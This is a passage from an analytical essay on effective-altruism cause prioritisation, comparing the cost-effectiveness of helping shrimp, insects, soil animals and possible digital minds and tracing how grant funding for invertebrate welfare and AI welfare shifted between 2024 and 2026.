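Grilo says that the fund does more good than running happy AIs for every exponent from 0 to 2. At the top of that range, this is only because it saves human lives, which alone make it about 1,100 times as good, while the soil animals add almost nothing. Shrimp stunning does more good than running happy AIs up to an exponent of about 1.4.

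The chance of sentience affects these estimates much less than the exponent does. Raising an AI's chance of sentience from 8% to 100% multiplies its expected welfare by about 12, while lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.188 multiplies a shrimp's by almost 80,000. Grilo gave Birnbaum a similar reason for not expecting the Digital Consciousness Model to change his mind much.

### What a dollar could do for AI

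Lucius Caviola, who co-writes a newsletter on digital minds, asked Grilo whether digital minds might produce welfare much more efficiently than humans do. Grilo guessed that current AIs produce less per operation, since they may not be sentient, but said he knew of no principled way to estimate it. Human brains evolved for survival and reproduction, and nothing suggests that they produce close to the most welfare a computation could. An AI would still need to produce 530 million times as much welfare per operation as a human to match the soil-animal figure, and 155,000 times as much to match the figure for shrimp stunning.

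A bigger problem with the AI side of the comparison is that Grilo estimated the cost of buying computing time for a happy mind, which hardly anyone who works on AI welfare proposes to do. They want to change how companies treat systems that the companies will pay to run anyway. Grilo accepts that cheaper ways to help probably exist. The fund he studied raises human welfare at about one-sixtieth of the cost of buying a healthy person's food, and a similar advantage for AI would bring the catch-up date forward by about 12 years.

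Advocacy could be much more cost-effective than that. For example, a hypothetical $1 million project might change how a company used $10 billion of computing, and make the AIs running on it better off by one healthy human year for each brain-year of operations. If the project succeeded and the AIs were sentient, it would produce 1.33 QALYs per dollar, 10,000 times Grilo's figure. That is more than the 0.7 he gives for campaigns to get hens out of cages, but less than the 20.6 for shrimp.

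Caviola also asked about norms or policies that could prevent large-scale suffering decades from now. Grilo was pessimistic because he thought the world would be so different after 29 doublings that acting now would be like trying, 61 years ago, to improve the lives of today's AIs. But 61 years is how long computing would take to reach his soil-animal figure. Large-scale digital suffering could start much earlier, and the experts in Birnbaum's survey thought there was about a 50% chance that the first digital minds would exist by 2050. Birnbaum made a similar point in reply to Grilo.

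### Are these lives good or bad?

Grilo's recommendation depended on two assumptions, that more farmland means fewer soil animals and that those animals have bad lives. By December 2025 he was very uncertain about both. One commenter added that intensive farming may favour fast-breeding kinds of nematode, which probably have worse lives than the kinds they replace. Farmland might then contain fewer nematodes but more suffering.

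The result is extremely sensitive to the average welfare assumed for soil animals. Grilo set this at −25% of the welfare of a fully happy one. He pointed out that only the average affects the result, so a person could use his figure while being unsure whether most of these lives are good or bad. In one of his examples, the chance that they are bad is 50.9%, though the percentiles he gives imply about 53%. If the average were +25% instead, that chance would fall only to about 47%, but the 70,600 QALYs of benefit would become 70,600 QALYs of harm. Grilo now recommends research on soil animals over any attempt to change their numbers.

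It is also unclear whether farmed insects' lives are bad overall. Sebo notes that many small animals have huge numbers of young, most of which soon die, and this is the usual reason for thinking that wild insects suffer more than they enjoy. That reason applies less clearly to farms, where workers feed the larvae and try to keep them alive until slaughter. Suppose there is a 55% chance that a farmed larva's life is bad and a 45% chance that it is equally good. In expectation, preventing that life then does a tenth of the good it would do if the life were certainly bad. This uncertainty therefore removes most of the expected value of campaigns to stop new farms, but it doesn't reduce the value of killing the larvae less painfully.

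Grilo doubts that even humane slaughter can be assumed to do more good than harm. If stunning raised the price of shrimp and buyers replaced 0.0374% of them with farmed fish, he estimates that the effect on soil animals in the land used to grow fish feed would outweigh the benefit to the shrimp. He also notes that soil holds about 600 million times as many bacteria and other microbes as nematodes, and wouldn't be surprised if the effects on microbes were larger still. Donors who counted all these effects couldn't use the method to justify anything except more research. Most would probably take that as a reason to limit which effects they count.

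### Following the numbers further

Sebo applies the same reasoning to insects and AI. He argues that because people have repeatedly drawn the moral circle too narrowly, any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient should get some consideration. He grants that if the circle includes too much, people might put things that feel nothing ahead of beings that suffer. He proposes giving some weight to everything above the threshold, and more to those that are more likely to matter.

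*The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) applies this to classical utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. It adapts the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a vast population of people with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one of very happy people. Sebo replaces the vast population with ants. If the ants would have more pleasure in total than the humans, utilitarians should prefer to create the ants, all else equal. If there are enough microbes, they could outweigh the ants even with a minute chance of being sentient. A civilisation spreading through space could probably create far more happy artificial minds than living ones.

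Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, puts numbers on the idea, using insects from a novel that scientists have bred to feel constant joy. He gives them a 0.1% chance of being sentient and, if they are, a millionth of a human lifetime's pleasure each. For the daily cost of keeping one person alive, he supposes, a farm could produce 100 million of them. Over a human life of 100,000 days:

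0.001 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000 human lifetimes of pleasure

Schwitzgebel's post gives the answer as a thousand, but the factors multiply to ten thousand. He adds that a computer could simulate the same joy without the insects, and invites readers who dislike the result to consider whether utilitarianism is wrong.

Sebo accepts these conclusions in theory but expects them to have less force in practice. People know much less about how to give good lives to insects than to large animals, and humanity has to survive for anyone to create happy minds in the far future. He thinks these reasons could weaken as knowledge improves.

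Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think Sebo may not follow his principles to their conclusion. There are about 10^19 insects. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, together they have over a thousand times as much as all living people, and even a 10% chance of that gives insects about a hundred times the expected capacity of humans. Prioritizing humans for their more sophisticated minds doesn't remove the difficulty, because future AIs might have more sophisticated minds than humans and deserve priority on the same grounds. The two philosophers don't say whether readers should accept that humans come last or reject one of the premises that imply it.

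They also question whether precaution can settle such choices. If a runaway trolley will hit either a neighbour or a colony of ten million ants, a cautious person might save the ants in case they are sentient, or save the neighbour because nobody doubts that she is.

Rejecting a premise affects some projects much more than others. Donors who see no duty to create happy beings can ignore the case for creating happy insects or AIs and still fund less painful slaughter. Those who disregard very small probabilities can leave out microbes and perhaps nematodes. Leaving out nematodes removes almost all of Grilo's soil-animal total, but farmed shrimp and possibly insects still count. Someone who thinks ant and human welfare can't be compared at all, as some philosophers do, can't use any of these calculations, but may still think it wrong to boil an animal alive.

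Shrimp stunning does better than paying to run happy AIs on most of these assumptions, provided the donor leaves out side effects on soil animals and welfare doesn't fall too steeply with brain size. This gives some support to helping farmed insects too, but nobody has shown that an insect project would be as cheap or work as well. The comparison is also of little use for judging efforts to influence how companies treat future AIs, because the value of those efforts depends on how many systems they would affect and whether the changes would last.

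## How grant money has moved since 2024

### An exit and a refusal

Until mid-2024, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, paid for much of Rethink Priorities' research, including its work on shrimp and farmed insects. That June, the foundation announced that it would leave a handful of areas, which together received less than 5% of its annual grants, and would not enter new ones for now. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that advises the foundation and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, posted the news on the EA Forum without listing all the areas. A commenter said they included invertebrates (farmed shrimp among them), wild animals, digital minds and gene editing.

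Digital minds don't quite belong on that list, because there Good Ventures turned down a new programme that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. With invertebrates, it was leaving a field where people depended on its money.

Moskovitz gave his reasons in the comments. He wrote that every area used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money, and that he wanted to use them where he had conviction. He gave insects as an example of an area where he lacked it. Work on insects competed with work on chickens, cows and pigs, and after long thought he was still not convinced, though he thought he could be. The sums were small, but areas like this kept accumulating. He preferred that someone who felt strongly about insects take over.

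Good Ventures did not cut its farm animal budget. Another participant explained that money from the discontinued work would go to other farm animal projects.

Moskovitz had different reasons for not funding work on digital minds. He thought digital minds deserved moral concern and that the work would not yet cost much, but he was fully occupied with AI safety. He hoped another funder in EA would pay for the work and explain it to the public. He first wrote that the subject encouraged people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in "Terminator scenarios". He later withdrew the remark, saying readers had misunderstood it.

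Several commenters suspected that the real reason was fear of bad publicity. Moskovitz thought this explanation was too narrow, but he did feel responsible for whatever his money led to. In 2019 Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later supported San Francisco's district attorney, Chesa Boudin. Many people in the city held the grant against Moskovitz, although it was for unrelated work and he had not voted for Boudin.

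Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure had also lost funding, replied that odd-sounding research had attracted other large donors to EA. Another commenter argued that shrimp stunning could find funders only because EA had once been willing to explore strange ideas, while other groups were already campaigning for hens before EA money arrived. Someone also pointed out that most of the past year's hostile press had been about areas that Good Ventures would keep funding. That is weak evidence that the other areas were safe, because journalists had hardly heard of them.

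The decision soon affected Rethink Priorities. The Navigation Fund, another grantmaker, agreed to support the group's insect work through 2026, but the group's other invertebrate projects and wild animal work had no secure funding. A staff member guessed that the decision had also cost the group significant funding for digital sentience research. If so, the refusal to enter that field also hurt some existing work.

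### Good Ventures returns to one of the two

On 1 October 2025, about sixteen months after the original decision, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds. Open Philanthropy had not yet decided which team would handle the grants or whether to invite applications. It didn't consider the new policy a huge change, because it was already directing more money from other donors.

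The announcement did not mention insects, shrimp or wild animals, and there is no sign that Good Ventures has since reopened any of these areas to funding. It is also unclear how much Coefficient Giving has granted for digital minds since the change.

Coefficient Giving's spending on farmed animals is easier to see. Its *Humane Fish Slaughter RFP* offered roughly $7 million in 2026 for technology that quickly stuns fish before slaughter, including small wild-caught fish. Abhi Kumar of its farm animal team announced a call for better meat alternatives, and the funding for it later grew to $30 million. The fish programme shows that Coefficient Giving will fund work on very numerous and unpopular animals, so Good Ventures' objection to insects can't simply be that they are too unlike the animals people usually care about.

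### New money for digital minds

Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, became the main organiser of funding for digital minds. In May 2025, *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (zdgroff, 2025) announced a consortium of Longview, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. The consortium offered fellowships for researchers and for people changing careers, and grants for applied projects such as workshops, new organisations and public communication. *Digital minds in 2025* describes this as the field's first large-scale funding call.

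The consortium planned to try many approaches and see which worked. zdgroff is an economist by training, with no background in philosophy or computer science, and saw no particular reason to be one of the few grantmakers in the area. zdgroff took on the work because hardly anyone else had.

No public total exists for the consortium's awards, but it clearly had more good proposals than it could pay for. Granted AI, a site that collects funding calls, reproduces a statement from Longview that about $2.5 million of vetted proposals had gone unfunded. That is around fourteen times what the Arthropoda Foundation spent in 2025.

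Longview Philanthropy's total giving sets a rough upper limit on its awards for digital minds. Its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that it gave over $50 million in 2025 to more than 50 projects on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. Only part of that total went to digital minds, and the whole was close to the $49 million that JWS had calculated for AI welfare alone in the 2024 debate.

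Longview Philanthropy ran another call for proposals in 2026, which closed on 24 July. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) gives a typical range of $50,000 to $2 million for project grants and $55,000 to $150,000 a year for research fellows. Longview identifies the small number of people in the field as the main obstacle, so it favours conferences, mentoring and other ways to bring people in. It also prefers rigorous, open-minded work to advocacy for a particular view, and is less likely to fund philosophy of mind that has no bearing on practical questions.

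The new call put more emphasis on whether an AI's experiences would be good or bad. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (zdgroff, 2026) describes this question as far more neglected than whether AIs are conscious at all. The call also invited research on whether models can report accurately on their own states. David Reinstein thinks these problems may be impossible to solve, so the grants will partly test whether he is right. Other new interests included trade between AI agents and the views of religious communities.

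### New money for invertebrates

The Navigation Fund supports work on both insect welfare and digital minds. It joined Longview's consortium and kept Rethink Priorities' insect work going after Good Ventures left. A donor can evidently take both causes seriously without first deciding which matters more. There are no figures on how the fund divides its money between them.

Hannah Tookey of Rethink Priorities expected the organisation to spend about $915,000 on invertebrate projects through the end of 2026, all of it from donors who had chosen that cause. The organisation would put no unrestricted money into projects specifically for invertebrates because it had very little, needed to maintain its reserves, and had several main unrestricted donors who preferred other work. Some unrestricted money would still go to broader animal research that might help invertebrates.

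Unrestricted gifts can be particularly useful to a new field. According to Rethink Priorities' *2025 results* (2025), they paid for the beginnings of its research on both digital consciousness and the moral weights of animals. But Grilo was encouraged by Tookey's answer. If an organisation already spends general funds on insects, it can respond to a new insect donation by moving those funds elsewhere. Rethink Priorities had none to move, so he reasoned that a donation would add to the total. (Other donors to its insect work could still decide to give less.)

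The EA Animal Welfare Fund pools donations and makes grants across animal causes, including invertebrate welfare. EA Animal Welfare Fund (2025) reported that $290,000 in early funding had launched campaigns that, within ten months, won promises covering billions of shrimp from six large European retailers. The benefit depends on whether suppliers carry out these promises. By then, the fund had made 45 grants totaling $4.2 million and was $11.6 million short of its 2026 funding goal.

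The Animal Welfare Fund's *July to December 2025* (2026) lists payments of $944,428 to 11 groups. Two of the grants were clearly for invertebrates. Crustacean Compassion received $137,000 over two years to push for humane slaughter rules for crabs, lobsters and prawns in Britain, and Rethink Priorities received $214,678 for a programme on shrimp, other invertebrates and wild animals. These two grants make up about 37% of the payments, but some of the money will help wild vertebrates, and neither grant was for insects alone. The fund also recommended that a partner give $148,000 to a shrimp campaign.

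Insect science gets much less money. The Arthropoda Foundation (2025) spent about $175,000 that year, including some $160,000 on seven studies, an average of around $23,000 each. It wanted at least $205,000 for 2026 and was about $55,000 short. A grant at the top of Longview's usual range would be more than eleven times the foundation's 2025 spending.

These are the closest things to comparable yearly sums:

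| Funder or organisation | Cause | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good Ventures | Digital minds | No figure | No figure |
| Longview and partners | Digital minds | No total for awards | No total for awards |
| Animal Welfare Fund | Invertebrates | Up to $351,678 paid, July to December | No figure |
| Arthropoda Foundation | Invertebrates | About $175,000 spent | At least $205,000 wanted |
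| Tookey, for Rethink Priorities | Invertebrates | No figure | About $915,000 expected |

Adding up the invertebrate rows could count the Animal Welfare Fund's grant to Rethink Priorities twice, because the $915,000 may already include it. The figures for digital minds have gaps, so it is impossible to say which cause received more.

Wild animal groups, which Good Ventures stopped funding at the same time, are still looking for money. In August 2026, Rethink Priorities and four other organisations estimated that they could use between $3.16 million and $8.23 million more in 2027.

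### A fund that compares causes

None of these funders publicly ranks insects against digital minds. The closest thing to a systematic comparison of causes is the Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities (2026) launched on 20 May. It pools donations and divides them among existing funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophe prevention.

The fund's model begins with estimates of what each of these funds achieves with more money. It then scores them under several worldviews. A worldview includes moral weights for different animals, a view of how much the future counts, an attitude to risk and a probability that AI will soon cause a catastrophe. Leaving the adjustment for risk aside, the score is roughly:

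score = effect × moral weight × weight for when it happens × (1 − chance of AI catastrophe)

As an invented example, suppose a grant prevents 1,000 years of shrimp suffering in the next five years. Under a worldview in which each of those years is worth 0.01 years of human life, the near future counts in full and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20%, the grant would score 1,000 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.8 = 8. The last factor, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, doesn't apply to funds that work on AI risk. Under a worldview in which shrimp have no weight, the grant would score zero.

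The model uses the scores to allocate a hypothetical $200 million in steps of $2 million. After each step, it lowers the scores of the funds that received money, because the best opportunities are usually funded first. It repeats this process with nine methods of settling disagreements between worldviews. One of them, Nash bargaining, treats the worldviews like parties negotiating a deal. The final split is a weighted average of the nine results.

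The model has separate moral weights for shrimp and other invertebrates, and some of the money can reach these animals through the EA Animal Welfare Fund. In May, Nick Laing put that fund's share at 13%. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000. At 13%, the Animal Welfare Fund would have received about $91,000 for all its work, including hens and fish.

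Digital minds have no dedicated fund in the model, though Rethink Priorities lists them, along with wild animals, as a possible longer-term addition. Their absence doesn't mean they scored badly, because a fund was included only if Rethink Priorities could find or estimate cost-effectiveness data for it and felt able to judge its area. Those requirements are harder for a new field to meet, however important it may be.

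Laing criticized the makeup of the team that built the model. He asked the AI Claude to rank the researchers' interests, and concluded that half had been strong advocates for animals and none had a special interest in global health. Two had worked on the project that estimated animals' moral weights. He considered the work excellent but worried that a team's opinions could affect a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices.

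Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, replied that Laing had looked at the wrong people. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, had started in global health, and specialists in that area had commented on the assumptions. Davis didn't think any EA organisation was unbiased, which was one reason for publishing the inputs. He asked critics to say which inputs were wrong. Laing answered that he had found the names through the fund's own website, and that even excellent economists reach opposite conclusions when they start from different views.

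Publishing the inputs lets a critic change a shrimp's moral weight and see how the results change. This helps less when the team has left out a cause, because there is no number to change. The funding is also somewhat circular. Rethink Priorities has received grants from the Animal Welfare Fund, The Navigation Fund and Longview, and money allocated using its model now goes to funds run by all three. It discloses these grants and says it assesses the funds independently.

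### Grants as evidence of priorities

Moskovitz wrote that he believed all the areas Good Ventures had dropped were valuable in expectation. Its exit from insect welfare therefore shows that its founders thought the benefit too uncertain to justify the attention the work required, not that they had calculated the benefit and found it too small. The return to digital minds is also hard to interpret, because the announcement gave no reason for it.

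Grant spending also depends on the number of grantmakers. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new hire on its AI teams would move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without enough staff the money often stays in an account. At that rate, one person would distribute over 30 times Rethink Priorities' planned spending on invertebrates. When funders are this short of staff, a small field can miss out on grants because nobody has time to assess its projects.

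Donors' restrictions also determine which animals get help. Much of the Arthropoda Foundation's money is informally reserved for farmed insects and shrimp. Mal Graham, who makes most of its decisions with Bob Fischer, said the foundation would run a round of grants on soil animals if someone paid for one, though both doubt that such a round should be a high priority.

When choosing grants, Fischer prefers precautions that make sense on many views, such as killing farmed insects faster, and species that scientists have already studied in some detail. He doesn't use the kind of expected-welfare calculation that Grilo does. For most insects and their relatives, he thinks the evidence is too thin to give even a rough probability of sentience. Grilo objected that this reasoning could equally justify ignoring insects and helping only vertebrates. Grilo still ranked Arthropoda first in the EA Forum's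 vote on where to donate, because its studies of farmed insects could build the expertise that research on soil animals will need.
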